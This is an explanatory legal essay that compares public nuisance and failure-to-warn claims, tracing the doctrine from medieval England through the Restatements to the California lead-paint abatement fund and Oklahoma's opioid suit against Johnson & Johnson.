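# Public nuisance and failure-to-warn claims for technological hazards that affect the whole public, from lead paint to frontier AI

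## What a public nuisance claim requires and how it differs from a failure-to-warn claim

Public nuisance is a legal claim, usually brought by a government, against someone who unreasonably interferes with a right that the whole public shares, such as the use of a highway or clean air. Lawyers call these public rights, to distinguish them from each person's own right not to be injured. Public nuisance is a tort, meaning a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award money or issue an order. Failure to warn is also a tort. People hurt by a product, or others acting on their behalf, bring this claim against a maker that did not adequately disclose a foreseeable danger.

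For most of its history, public nuisance law dealt with local problems such as blocked roads, foul ponds and brothels. Since the 1990s, US states, counties and cities have used it to sue the makers of tobacco, lead paint, opioids, fossil fuels and social media, and in 2026 Florida and California used it to sue OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. How well it suits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the systems that companies build on them) depends first on what the claim requires and what a plaintiff would have to prove in a failure-to-warn suit instead.

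### From blocked roads to the Restatements

*The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (Kendrick, 2023) traces the doctrine to medieval England, where the first cases concerned encroachments on royal land and on public roads, which also belonged to the Crown. By the mid-1300s it had expanded to cover interference with a public market and smoke from a lime-pit that troubled a whole town. In the 1660s, William Sheppard's list of common nuisances included butchers, brewers and apothecaries who sold goods unfit for human consumption. William Blackstone's 1769 catalogue included obstructed rivers, pigs in towns, unlicensed stage plays, fireworks and eavesdroppers.

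Public nuisance began as a minor crime that judges defined case by case. It became a civil matter largely for practical reasons. Prosecution punished the offender, but people mostly wanted the nuisance to stop. In 1752 a plaintiff asked the English Court of Chancery to close a neighbour's hospital, where people deliberately caught smallpox to become immune. The plaintiff did not want to risk catching it while waiting for a criminal case to finish. The court refused because any nuisance was public and therefore a matter for the attorney general. Later courts took the decision to mean that the attorney general could sue at a private citizen's request, and such suits soon became more common than prosecutions. They also worked better against the corporations that caused much of the pollution in the nineteenth century, because corporations were hard to prosecute but easy to sue.

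American states inherited public nuisance doctrine and used it to sue over pollution from other states. In 1901 the US Supreme Court let Missouri proceed against Illinois over Chicago's sewage in the Mississippi, and in 1907 it ruled for Georgia against two Tennessee copper companies whose sulphur fumes were damaging Georgia's air and forests. By the mid-twentieth century, most, if not all, state legislatures had enacted general public nuisance statutes.

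Lawyers now most often quote the definition of public nuisance from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Its Restatements summarise the common law (law made through judges' decisions), but courts don't have to follow them. In 1970 William Prosser, who was drafting the Second Restatement of Torts, proposed that only a *criminal* interference with a public right should count as a public nuisance. Some members wanted an even narrower rule, while others objected that Prosser's proposal would hold back environmental law. According to Kendrick, the meeting broke down in conflict, Prosser resigned soon afterwards, and the next draft expressly rejected the idea that a public nuisance must be a crime.

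The final text, section 821B (1979), defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". It then gives three circumstances that may make an interference unreasonable:

- the conduct significantly interferes with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience;
- a statute, ordinance or regulation forbids the conduct;
- the conduct is continuing, or has a permanent or long-lasting effect, and the actor knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

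Because "or" joins the three, conduct that breaks no statute can qualify, and a significant interference with public health may be enough by itself.

In 2020 the institute published a much narrower rule, section 8 of the Third Restatement's volume on Liability for Economic Harm. Under that rule, reproduced in Sharkey's *Public Nuisance as Modern Business Tort* (2022), a person whose wrongful conduct "harms or obstructs a public resource or public property" is liable for the resulting economic losses if the claimant's losses are "distinct in kind" from the community's. A comment to the section excludes suits over products such as tobacco, firearms and lead paint, on the ground that products liability, the law of defective goods, handles mass harms from products better. Whether selling a product can ever be a public nuisance is still in dispute. Section 8 governs the recovery of economic losses,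 and its text does not set out what an official must show to have a nuisance stopped, so it narrows section 821B without fully replacing it.

### The California and Oklahoma statutes

Where a legislature has defined nuisance by statute, courts start from that definition. Section 3479 of the California Civil Code covers anything that is "injurious to health" or "indecent or offensive to the senses", or that obstructs the free use of property or public ways. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole neighbourhood or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. Section 3494 allows any public body or officer authorized by law to abate a public nuisance, which means ending it or removing its source, by court order or at the defendant's expense.

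The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Statutes Title 50. Nuisances* defines a public nuisance, in section 2, in almost the same words as California, but its general definition of a nuisance, in section 1, is different. Under section 1, a nuisance "consists in unlawfully doing an act, or omitting to perform a duty", where the act or omission "annoys, injures or endangers the comfort, repose, health, or safety of others" or has one of several other effects. This definition starts from someone's unlawful conduct, whereas California's starts from a harmful thing. Oklahoma's health clause is, if anything, wider than California's because it expressly includes endangering people, but the word "unlawfully" narrows the definition and lets a defendant argue that its conduct was lawful.

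Neither state imposes public nuisance liability for conduct that a statute expressly authorises. California's Supreme Court reads that exception narrowly, requiring that the legislature contemplated the very act that causes the injury. A general licence to run a business would not meet that test.

### The elements of public nuisance

To tell a jury what it must decide, California judges can use a model instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025). Under it, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant created a condition, or permitted one to exist, that was harmful to health or met another part of the statutory definition. The condition must have affected a substantial number of people at the same time, and an ordinary person would have to be reasonably annoyed or disturbed by it. The seriousness of the harm must outweigh the social utility of the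 defendant's conduct. The conduct must also have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, which means that it contributed materially, even if others contributed too. The instruction also lists lack of consent, which some California courts treat as a defence rather than an element, and special injury, which only private plaintiffs must prove.

Negligence is not a required element of public nuisance. A nuisance can be intentional or negligent, and a defendant may sometimes be liable without negligence, but a nuisance claim that rests on the same lack of care as a negligence claim succeeds or fails with it. In *People v. ConAgra*, a 2017 decision about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that the defendant had "knowingly created or assisted in the creation of" the interference with the public right, and that this interference was both substantial and unreasonable. The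 court also held that the defendant need not own or control the property, or be able to abate the nuisance. Other courts require the defendant to have control of the thing that causes the harm at the time it causes it. Sources also differ on whether the nuisance must be one that somebody can fix. *Litigating Public Nuisance Claims* (Mullenix, 2023) lists "abatable" as one of four elements of the modern claim, but the California instruction does not.

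### The elements of failure to warn

A failure-to-warn claim arises from the sale of a product, which can be defective even if its design and manufacture are flawless, because nobody told the user what it might do. California lets the injured person sue in strict liability, in negligence, or in both. A strict liability claim can succeed even if the seller had a sensible reason for not warning, whereas a negligence claim requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned of it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) lists seven elements for the strict liability claim, which can be grouped into four.

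**A danger known or knowable.** Generally accepted scientific knowledge at the time of sale must have been enough to reveal the risk. A manufacturer's ignorance is no excuse, because California courts hold it to the knowledge of an expert in the field. The manufacturer may, however, defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the risk with the science of the time. This element is therefore hard to prove for new technologies, whose harms often appear only after wide use, though in some cases the duty to warn continues for as long as the product is in use.

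A failure-to-warn claim requires an inadequate warning about a substantial danger that ordinary consumers would not have recognised. The jury usually decides whether a warning was adequate. The maker must normally warn the user, but for prescription drugs and many medical devices it must warn the doctor, and a proper warning to the doctor fulfils its duty to the patient.

A failure-to-warn plaintiff must show that the product caused the injury and that someone would have acted on a better warning in a way that could have prevented it. Justice Groban (2024) addressed this second requirement for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*. Michelle Himes had undergone electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression, and she alleged that the device's maker had not told her doctor that it could cause permanent brain damage and memory loss. The evidence showed that her doctor would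 have prescribed the treatment even with a stronger warning. The court held that she could still prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on to her, and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even against the doctor's recommendation. Her own belief in hindsight would not settle the question.

**Injury.** The plaintiff must have suffered harm. A risk of harm is not enough.

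The third element is the hardest for plaintiffs to prove because it depends on what the user would have done if warned. Many states, including Oklahoma, make this easier with the *heeding presumption*, under which the court assumes that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the defendant proves otherwise. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *The Heeding Presumption's Evolving Role in Pharma Suits*, traces the presumption to a line in the Second Restatement under which a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". That line protects sellers who gave a warning, but courts have used the same assumption to help plaintiffs who received none. According to Hoffman (2017), the Missouri Supreme Court adopted the presumption because a plaintiff would otherwise have to prove what she would have done, while the court would have to exclude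 her evidence on that point as speculation.

Nevada's Supreme Court rejected the presumption because warnings "often go unread or, where read, ignored", as quoted in the law firm Butler Snow's *Do Warnings Work*. California does not recognise the presumption either, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case*.

A failure-to-warn claim can fail for lack of evidence that the injured person would have heeded a warning. In New York, the trial judge Jaffe (2017), in *Castorina v A.C. & S*, threw out a claim against a boiler maker over asbestos after the jury had heard all the evidence. Robert Castorina had died of lung cancer. He had smoked heavily for 50 years and admitted that he never paid attention to the warnings on cigarette packets, and neither he nor his wife had testified that he would have heeded one about asbestos. Jaffe found no clear state authority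 for presuming that he would have, although some federal judges applying New York law had made that presumption. She also remarked that the burden is light, and that a bare assertion by the plaintiff, a relative or a workmate would meet it. That is true in a single case, but if a hazard had affected a million people, someone would have to make the assertion for each of them.

### Special injury, and why governments sue

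Public nuisance avoids that difficulty, but a private person can sue only for special injury, which means harm different in kind, not just in degree, from what the rest of the public suffers. The California and Oklahoma statutes both let a private person sue if the nuisance is "specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise". If a blocked road delays one driver for an hour and others for ten minutes, the longer delay alone is not a special injury.

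Oddly, the rule makes it less likely that any one victim can sue when a harm spreads more widely and its victims are more alike, a point Sharkey takes from earlier work by Denise Antolini. Commercial fishermen who lose their living when a spill fouls public waters are among the few private claimants whom courts have regularly allowed to sue. Someone whose own land suffers can avoid the rule by suing for private nuisance, a separate tort that protects landowners. The Second Restatement would also let a citizen sue for abatement as a representative of the public. California's appeal courts have disagreed about how strictly the rule applies to people with bodily injuries.

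Usually, though, a government brings the public nuisance claim. An official sues *parens patriae*, as "parent of the nation", on behalf of everyone in the jurisdiction, and does not have to show a special injury. Section 731 of the California Code of Civil Procedure lets district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys bring such a suit in the name of the people. According to Kendrick, officials sue because regulators and legislatures have failed, or seem to have failed, to deal with a catastrophe, and because the executive branch can start a lawsuit by itself.

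Public nuisance also has tactical advantages for plaintiffs. SparrowSmith, in *Oklahoma's 'Painful' Opioid Litigation Reversal May Spell Trouble for Big Pharma Settlements*, points out that Oklahoma's theory in its opioid suit did not require proof of what had made any individual consumer ill. Under that theory, the defendant also could not argue that users had been careless or had accepted the risk. In many states, the economic loss rule bars negligence suits for purely financial losses, such as a county's bills for ambulances and treatment. Courts have traditionally not applied the rule to public nuisance, although Sharkey cites decisions that do, including one from the Illinois Supreme Court in a suit over handguns.

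### Abatement and damages

Governments and injured people also win different remedies. The defence lawyers' association IADC explains in its *History of Public Nuisance* that English courts of law awarded money, while separate courts of equity gave orders. The distinction outlived the separate courts. Damages compensate the injured person for past harm, while abatement deals with a hazard that still exists. Obtaining one does not rule out the other. Under section 6 of Oklahoma's Title 50, for example, abating a nuisance does not affect anyone's right to damages for the time it existed.

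Sometimes the defendant cannot practically do the cleanup itself, for instance when the hazard is inside thousands of private homes. A court may then order the defendant to pay into an abatement fund, which finances public programmes to remove or reduce the nuisance. The defendant pays money in either case, so a fund can look much like damages, but the two are distinguished by what the money is for.

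| | Public nuisance | Failure to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts | The community's, as holder of a public right | The injured person's |
| Who sues | Usually a state, county or city; a private person only with special injury | The injured person, or the family or estate |
| What conduct is wrongful | Creating, or helping to create, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | Selling a product without an adequate warning of a known or knowable danger |
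| What the plaintiff must prove about causation | The conduct was a substantial factor in the condition that harms the public | The product injured this person, and an adequate warning would have prevented it |
| Which defences apply | Express statutory authority; social utility that outweighs the harm; in some courts, lack of control | The danger was obvious or unknowable; the user already knew of it; unforeseeable misuse; the plaintiff's own fault |
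| What the court can order | Abatement, including payments into an abatement fund; damages for those with special injury, and in some courts for governments | Damages |

### One leaking tank, two claims

Suppose solvent is leaking from a factory's buried tank and slowly moving towards the wells that supply a town. Nobody is ill yet.

The city attorney can sue the factory's owner for public nuisance now. Solvent in a water supply is harmful to health, it affects everyone on the supply at once, and any ordinary person would object to it. The owner may point to the factory's jobs and goods, but the conduct at issue is letting a tank leak, which has little social utility. If a second factory is leaking into the same groundwater, the first is still liable if its share is a substantial factor in the contamination. The owner may also object that nobody has drunk the solvent, but that objection is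 fairly weak because Oklahoma's statute covers conduct that "endangers" health, and California courts have allowed officials to abate a fire hazard before a fire. The court can order the owner to empty the tank, clean the groundwater and pay for filters at the wells.

Suppose the solvent reaches the city's water and one resident falls ill. The city's suit gets her clean water but no compensation. If she brings her own nuisance claim, she will have to argue that her illness is different in kind from the fouled water all her neighbours endure. A failure-to-warn claim against the factory would not help her, because the factory sold her nothing.

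A failure-to-warn claim would most naturally be against the company that made the tank. Suppose the company knew that this solvent eats through the tank's seams but left that out of the manual, and fumes from a split seam injured a factory worker. The claim also depends on whether a warning would have changed anything. In California, the worker needs evidence that it would have, such as the plant manager's testimony that she would have bought a different tank. In a state with the heeding presumption, the tank maker would have to prove that it would not have, for example by showing that the manager never read manuals. If the worker was a chemist who should have known what the solvent does to such seams, the maker can raise the "sophisticated user" defence described in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense*. If the worker wins, he receives damages for his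 injuries, but the judgment does not require anyone to repair the tank.

If the factory's owner is bankrupt, the town may want to sue the tank maker for public nuisance as well. Under the *ConAgra* formula, the town would have to prove that the maker knowingly assisted in creating the hazard, so the case would depend mainly on what the maker knew about the seams. A court that requires control would probably rule against the town regardless of what the maker knew, because the maker gave up control when it sold the tank.

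## Lead paint: a verdict reversed in Rhode Island and an abatement fund upheld in California

The makers of lead paint were in much the same position as the tank maker in that example. They had sold their product decades before it harmed the children, and by then it was on other people's walls. State and local governments sued them for public nuisance, and Sherwin-Williams and NL Industries lost at trial in both Rhode Island and California. Rhode Island's highest court reversed the jury's verdict for the state, but a California appeal court upheld most of a judge's order that three companies pay for a clean-up.

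The hazard was the same in both states. Paint sold up to the 1940s could be as much as half lead, according to the evidence in the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017). All paint eventually deteriorates, and painted surfaces on windows and doors rub together and shed dust. Small children get the dust on their hands and then in their mouths. The lead irreversibly damages their brains, and experts testified at the trial that no level of exposure is known to be safe. The United States banned lead paint in 1978, but the ban did not remove the old paint. In 2013 more than 2,000 California children had over 10 micrograms of lead in each decilitre of blood. Another 15,000 or more had over 5 micrograms, a level that only 2.5% of young children in the country exceed.

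### Why a duty to warn did little for these children

In 1930, the painter or householder who bought a tin of white lead (the lead carbonate pigment in most of this paint) was the one who needed a warning about it. A child who swallowed the dust in 2010 had not bought the paint and could not have read a label. Her lawyers could argue that a proper warning would have led the buyer to choose a different paint, but they would have to prove this about someone she did not know and who had probably died.

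In 1910, Congress considered a bill that would have required products containing white lead to carry a skull and crossbones and the word "poison". A lawyer for nearly all the country's leading paint manufacturers told the committee that the label would frighten consumers, and the bill failed.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2006) explained that product liability law, with few exceptions, lets an injured person recover only from the company that made the particular product. Even when a child clearly had lead poisoning, plaintiffs usually could not prove who had made the paint on their walls. None of the California defendants claimed that it could distinguish its own lead paint from a competitor's at any given address. Some plaintiffs proposed market-share liability, under which each maker pays in proportion to its sales. A few courts had accepted that theory for DES, a drug given to pregnant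 women, but by 2006 it had succeeded only once against the lead industry.

Public nuisance suits did not always avoid this difficulty. The Missouri Supreme Court rejected a suit by St. Louis in 2007 because the city could not identify whose paint it had paid to remove. An Illinois appeals court had rejected a similar suit by Chicago in 2005, partly for the same reason.

Filing deadlines were another obstacle. The California governments originally sued for fraud, strict liability, negligence and unfair business practices as well as nuisance, as the California Supreme Court recounted in 2010. They lost the unfair-practices claim because they had brought it too late, according to The UCL Practitioner's *New UCL statute of limitations decision* (2006). Public nuisance claims are less restricted by deadlines. When Rhode Island's case reached its Supreme Court, Legal Newsline reported, an assistant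 attorney general quoted a Latin maxim meaning "Time does not run against the sovereign". Similarly, section 3490 of California's Civil Code says that no lapse of time can legalise a public nuisance that actually obstructs a public right. ConAgra argued that the governments had waited too long, but the appeal court rejected the argument under that section.

Damages would also have come too late, because a products claim cannot be brought until someone has been injured, and the harm lead does to a child's brain is permanent.

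### Rhode Island: no public right and no control

Rhode Island's attorney general sued several former makers of lead pigment in 1999, along with the Lead Industries Association (LIA), a trade association formed by lead producers in 1928. The trial took four months and was the longest civil jury trial in the state's history, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008). On 22 February 2006 the jury found that the cumulative presence of lead pigment on buildings throughout the state was a public nuisance. It held Sherwin-Williams, NL and Millennium Holdings responsible, as the trial judge recorded in *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (Silverstein 2007). Because the finding concerned the pigment's cumulative presence, the jury could treat all the pigment in Rhode Island as one nuisance to which each company had contributed, and nobody had to match a company's pigment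 to a particular house. Goodwin's *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State's Public Nuisance Claim* (2008) put the estimated cost of the clean-up at $2.4 billion.

On 1 July 2008, Rhode Island's Supreme Court reversed the verdict 4–0. The court held in *State v. Lead Industries, Ass'n, Inc* (Williams, Suttell and colleagues, 2008) that the judge should have dismissed the nuisance claim before trial, which made the four months of evidence irrelevant. The state's complaint lacked two elements the justices considered essential, and they did not believe the state could ever supply them.

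One requirement was interference with a public right. The justices confined public rights to resources the community shares, such as air, water and public rights of way, and required that the interference deprive every member of the community of something to which all are entitled. Lead paint harms people inside private homes, so on this view it causes private injuries, however many homes are affected. The justices relied on a comment in the Second Restatement that conduct does not become a public nuisance merely because it interferes with many people's use of their land.

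The other was control. The state had to allege that the companies controlled the pigment when it harmed children, but they had given up control when they sold it. This requirement makes some sense, because a nuisance suit is meant to end a hazard, and a homeowner can scrape a windowsill when a pigment company cannot. But a company can pay for work it cannot do itself, and a rule based only on control at the time of harm will excuse nearly every manufacturer, regardless of what it knew or told its customers. Oklahoma's Supreme Court later applied the same requirement against that state's opioid suit.

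The Rhode Island justices took the harm seriously, but they wrote that public nuisance law "simply does not provide a remedy" for it, however grave the problem (quoted in JURIST's *Lead paint makers not liable for causing public nuisance*, 2008). Their position on public rights is easier to defend than their position on control. If enough private injuries made a public nuisance, any defective product that sold well would qualify, and there would be little need for a separate law of defective products.

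New Jersey's Supreme Court had reached a similar result a year earlier, by four votes to two according to Claims Journal's *N.J. High Court Stifles Suit Against Lead Paint Makers* (2007). Twenty-six towns and counties wanted the makers to pay for finding and removing lead paint, treating residents and educating the public. A 1971 state law called hazardous lead paint in a home a public nuisance but required the owner to remove it, and the majority, in an opinion by Hoens (2007), *In Re Lead Paint Litigation*, refused to shift that burden to the makers. The majority also held that only someone in control of a nuisance is liable for it, that public bodies with no special injury cannot collect damages, and that failure-to-warn claims belong under products liability law. The court objected to imposing strict liability on the makers of ordinary goods that were "legal when sold" and had become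 dangerous through age and poor maintenance, according to a passage quoted in the ABA Journal's *Second Lead-Paint Suit Fails*. The ruling carries less weight in states whose legislatures have not made owners responsible for the clean-up.

### California: liability for knowing promotion

Santa Clara County and other California governments sued in 2000 and lost before trial. In March 2006, the California Court of Appeal's decision in *County of Santa Clara v. Atlantic Richfield Company* revived the nuisance claim they had brought on behalf of the people of the state. The companies had argued that this was a products liability suit under another name. The court disagreed because the governments alleged that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that this use would create a hazard. It called such conduct "far more egregious than simply producing a defective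 product or failing to warn" of a defect. Neither making and selling lead paint nor failing to warn of its dangers would have been enough for liability.

The court built on an earlier California decision about the city of Modesto, under which a company could be liable for nuisance if it instructed buyers to use its products in a hazardous way. The court also said, in a passage reproduced by RT Specialty, that a government seeking abatement can get relief before the hazard has injured anyone.

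Under this theory, the government must prove that the company actually knew of the hazard and actively encouraged the hazardous use, which is more than a failure-to-warn claim requires. But unlike a failure-to-warn plaintiff, it does not have to produce an injured person, identify the maker of any particular coat of paint, or show what a particular buyer would have done with a better label.

The line between promoting a dangerous use and failing to warn of it is not always clear, though. A company that recommends white lead for playrooms without saying that it is poisonous has done both. New Jersey's judges focused on the omission and treated the case as a products claim, while California's focused on the recommendation and treated it as a nuisance. Part of the difference came from how the lawyers in each state had written their complaints. Still, the California theory excluded a lot of evidence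 at trial.

When the California trial opened, Carrier Management (2013) reported that the companies had already won similar suits in seven states. Ten cities and counties, including Los Angeles County, San Francisco and San Diego, were suing five companies. Judge James Kleinberg heard the case without a jury because the governments sought only abatement. He cleared DuPont and Atlantic Richfield, in Atlantic Richfield's case mainly because little evidence connected its predecessors to the ten cities and counties. He found against Sherwin-Williams, NL and ConAgra, a grocery company that had inherited the liabilities of W.P. Fuller, a large West Coast paint maker, through a series of mergers.

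### Proving what the companies knew

Unlike a plaintiff in a strict liability claim over warnings, the governments had to prove that each company actually knew of the danger. They could use circumstantial evidence, but it had to show that the company *must* have known, not just that it *should* have known.

The evidence against Sherwin-Williams was the most direct. In 1900 its in-house magazine, *The Chameleon*, described white lead as "a deadly cumulative poison" and said it tends to crumble from the surface. The company replied that the article was about outdoor paint. The appeal court thought the judge could reasonably infer that Sherwin-Williams understood the risk to be worse indoors, where small children spend most of their time.

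For NL and Fuller, the court relied on what was common knowledge in their industry. Witnesses at the 1910 congressional hearing described particles of white lead coming loose from doors and windowsills and poisoning people who breathed them in. In 1914, an official of the paint manufacturers' association published a speech calling white lead dust in a room "very dangerous" to the people living there. The court considered it unreasonable to suppose that the industry's leading companies had not heard of the danger.

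The evidence from the 1930s is stronger because it concerns children. The LIA, whose members then included all three companies, passed on reports to its members that paint on toys, cradles and woodwork frequently poisoned children, and that a small amount of lead could kill a child. Speakers at its 1935 annual meeting acknowledged thousands of childhood cases a year. Sherwin-Williams and NL sent people to a 1937 LIA conference on lead poisoning, and Fuller received a transcript. To avoid bad publicity, the head of the LIA asked attendees not to discuss what they had learned.

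The companies answered that the judge was attributing modern medical knowledge to them, and the science had indeed advanced. A defence expert testified that no test for lead in blood existed until the 1930s, and that researchers did not recognise until 1974 that children were swallowing lead in household dust as well as in flakes and chips of paint. As late as 1970, the US Surgeon General treated a blood lead level of 40 micrograms per decilitre as suggesting excessive absorption, eight times the reference value that federal health officials adopted in 2012. The court held that the companies did not have to know the exact route into the body or the smallest harmful dose, as long as they knew that lead paint indoors put children at serious risk.

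That seems right for the 1930s and later. It is less convincing for 1914, because the hearing and the speech were about breathing in dust and did not single out children. The appeal court asked only whether the evidence could reasonably support Kleinberg's findings, and did not have to decide which reading of the evidence was best.

### Old advertisements as a cause

The governments submitted hundreds of advertisements, and the appeal court found that many proved nothing. Some promoted lead paint only for exteriors. Others advertised a brand without naming a paint, or named a paint that nobody had shown to contain lead. Hardware shops had placed some of the Fuller advertisements, and there was no sign that Fuller was involved.

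The remaining evidence was still damaging, especially for NL. In 1929 it published a children's painting book in which a character called the Dutch Boy Painter tells readers that his lead paint will make their playroom shine. A 1949 salesman's manual described the book as one of the company's most successful promotions. NL was still recommending white lead for interior walls in a 1950 customer handbook. A 1931 Fuller brochure gave directions for using its lead paint indoors. The individual evidence against Sherwin-Williams was thinner, consisting mainly of two 1904 newspaper advertisements that recommended a lead paint for "inside" use.

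All three also took part in the LIA's Forest Products campaign, which ran from 1934 to 1941. Sherwin-Williams helped fund it from 1937. The campaign persuaded lumber companies to recommend lead paint, and it persuaded makers of windows and doors to attach labels featuring lead paint to 20 million of their products. Windows and doors are among the worst places for lead paint because they produce so much dust.

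The court used California's substantial factor test to connect these promotions with paint on walls in 2013. The test requires a contribution that is "more than negligible or theoretical", but even a very minor force is enough if it actually causes harm. The LIA had told its members in 1935 that some makers of lead-free paint were adding lead to their formulas because of the campaign. For the court, it was enough that the judge could infer that at least some people had followed the advice on the labels and in the brochures.

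The nuisance claim differs most from a failure-to-warn claim in whether the plaintiff must prove how a particular person responded to a warning or advertisement. Robert Castorina's asbestos claim in New York failed because there was no testimony that he would have heeded a warning. In California, the plaintiffs did not have to identify a homeowner who had heeded an advertisement, because it was safe to assume that some had across ten cities and counties and several decades.

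The court used the same reasoning to resolve the problem of identifying whose paint was in the homes. The companies argued that each could be liable only if its own paint was still in a large number of homes. The court answered that they were liable for promoting lead paint, so it did not matter who had made the paint that people then bought. The LIA's advertisements had not named any manufacturer.

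Each company found liable was responsible for the whole cost of abatement, and the court left the companies to divide it among themselves. A statistician called by Sherwin-Williams testified that the company's share of all the lead used in California between 1894 and 2009 was 0.1%, although the tonnages the court reported from his testimony give a share of about 3%. He counted only lead that Sherwin-Williams manufactured itself, and a company's share of all lead is a poor measure of its share of the paint inside homes.

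The evidence of causation had weaknesses. The LIA had an obvious reason to tell its members that the campaigns they paid for had worked. Use of lead paint fell over the long run despite the campaigns, and the court acknowledged in a footnote that sales might not have fallen any faster without one of them.

The court limited the companies' liability because it found no evidence that any of the three had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, and it would not assume that earlier advertisements kept influencing painters for another 30 years. The governments argued that the presence of lead paint in later homes proved the promotions had worked. The court objected that this reasoning would eliminate causation as an element. It had pointed to surviving paint in the older homes as a sign that the LIA's campaigns had succeeded, but for those homes there were also advertisements from the relevant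 period.

### A public right inside private homes

The companies made the argument about public rights that had succeeded in Rhode Island. They said the public has no right to enter a private house, so a child poisoned in one is not exercising any public right. The California court replied that the community has a right to "housing that does not poison children". It said housing, like water, electricity and sewers, is an essential resource that nearly everyone depends on.

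The comparison is imperfect because households on one water main drink the same water, while two houses on the same street may have only their age in common. And if housing is a shared resource because everyone needs it, then food and clothing might be too. The court had firmer support in California's nuisance statute, which it considered broader than the Restatement that Rhode Island's justices had used.

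The California court also distinguished the defeats in other states, saying that none of those courts had weighed evidence like that presented to Kleinberg. That distinction is weak for Rhode Island, whose justices had ruled that no evidence could rescue the claim. The two courts disagreed about the law, since California did not require control and defined a public right more broadly.

### The abatement fund

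Kleinberg ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for the ten cities and counties. The money was for inspecting homes, educating residents and dealing with the worst hazards. Contractors would replace lead-painted windows and doors, stabilise the paint on walls, and cover or remove contaminated soil. Owners could choose whether to take part. The programme would last four years, and any money left at the end would go back to the companies.

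The companies argued that the abatement fund was a damages award in disguise, which California does not allow when a government sues on behalf of the people to abate a nuisance. The appeal court answered that the fund could pay only for removing hazards that still existed. It could not reimburse the cities and counties for past spending or homeowners for earlier repairs, and it could not compensate children who already had lead poisoning.

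The evidence of causation did not extend past 1950, so the appeal court sent the case back for the fund to be recalculated to cover only homes built before 1951. This greatly reduced the number of homes covered. Los Angeles County had more than 2.6 million homes built before 1978, of which roughly 900,000 were built before 1950. Santa Clara County had about 426,000 homes built before 1978, of which about 61,000 were built before 1950.

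The California Supreme Court refused to hear the companies' appeal in February 2018, according to an update to *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (Neltner, 2017). The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, according to the Santa Clara County Counsel, whose office had led the case. The settlement came 19 years after the governments first sued and was a little over a quarter of Kleinberg's original figure, though his figure had included the newer homes.

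### Lawful advertising, decades later

Selling lead paint for homes was legal in the United States until 1978, and the advertisements at issue had appeared between 1904 and 1950. The companies complained of "retroactive liability". The Pacific Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting them, argued that due process protected them because their conduct had been legal at the time. It also warned that businesses would avoid California if lawfully selling a product could lead to unlimited liability years later.

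The court denied that it was applying a new rule to old conduct. Creating a public nuisance had been unlawful in California since the 1800s, it said, so knowingly promoting a hazardous use was as wrongful in 1930 as in 2017. The lack of a ban on lead paint did not change this, because no statute had expressly authorised anyone to recommend white lead for nurseries. The court cited an earlier case in which a city could act against a dangerous building even though the building had complied with every law in force when it was built 36 years earlier.

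The court also rejected the idea that it was punishing the companies. They had to pay to remove a hazard that they had helped to create and that was still injuring children, but they did not have to pay a fine or punitive damages. On free speech, the court held that recommending a paint for interiors implies that it is safe there. If a company knew otherwise, its advertisement was misleading, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. The California Supreme Court had already observed in 2010 that the remedy would not stop the companies from saying anything in future.

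This reply is persuasive about blame but less so about notice. A nuisance statute as general as California's gives a business very little warning of what it prohibits. A paint executive who read it in 1930 would have found nothing about advertising and could hardly have guessed that a court would later treat private houses as a shared public resource. The $1.15 billion is also a heavy burden, whether or not it counts as punishment.

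However, the rule required little of the companies at the time. They had only to stop recommending white lead for the inside of homes once they knew what it did to children. They could have kept making it and selling it for other uses, and they did not have to foresee the 1978 ban. Other paints were available. In his 1914 speech, the manufacturers' own official had said that lead-free wall paints were "more sanitary" and had already largely replaced white lead on walls and ceilings.

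## Oklahoma's reversed opioid judgment against Johnson and Johnson

Oklahoma's suit over opioid painkillers, like California's over lead paint, argued that a company had misled people into using its product dangerously. Oklahoma won $465 million from the drug maker Johnson & Johnson at trial in 2019. The state's highest court reversed the entire judgment in 2021, partly because it thought the state was essentially alleging a failure to warn, and that such claims belong in product liability law.

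### One claim and one defendant

On 30 June 2017 Oklahoma's attorney general, Mike Hunter, sued three groups of opioid makers: J&J, Teva, and Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin. He alleged public nuisance, fraud, unjust enrichment and breaches of the state's Medicaid laws. In April 2019, less than two months before the trial, he dropped five of his six claims and kept only nuisance. He called it the state's "strongest cause of action" in an interview reported in Michigan Public's *Oklahoma Drops Some Claims To 'Refocus' Lawsuit Against Opioid-Makers* (2019). He also accused the companies of stalling, according to Courthouse News. Hunter acknowledged in PBS's *Oklahoma drops some claims in lawsuit against opioid manufacturers* that the change meant a judge would decide the case instead of a jury.

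Purdue settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million, so J&J went to trial alone. Its fentanyl patches and its tapentadol and tramadol tablets made up only 3% of Oklahoma's opioid prescriptions. Hunter called the company a "kingpin" because two of its subsidiaries had also supplied ingredients to other opioid makers (Murphy and Miller, 2019, *Oklahoma judge reduces J&J order in opioid lawsuit by $107 million*). But the state conceded that J&J was not liable for selling those ingredients, which federal regulators had authorised, so its remaining case was about J&J's marketing.

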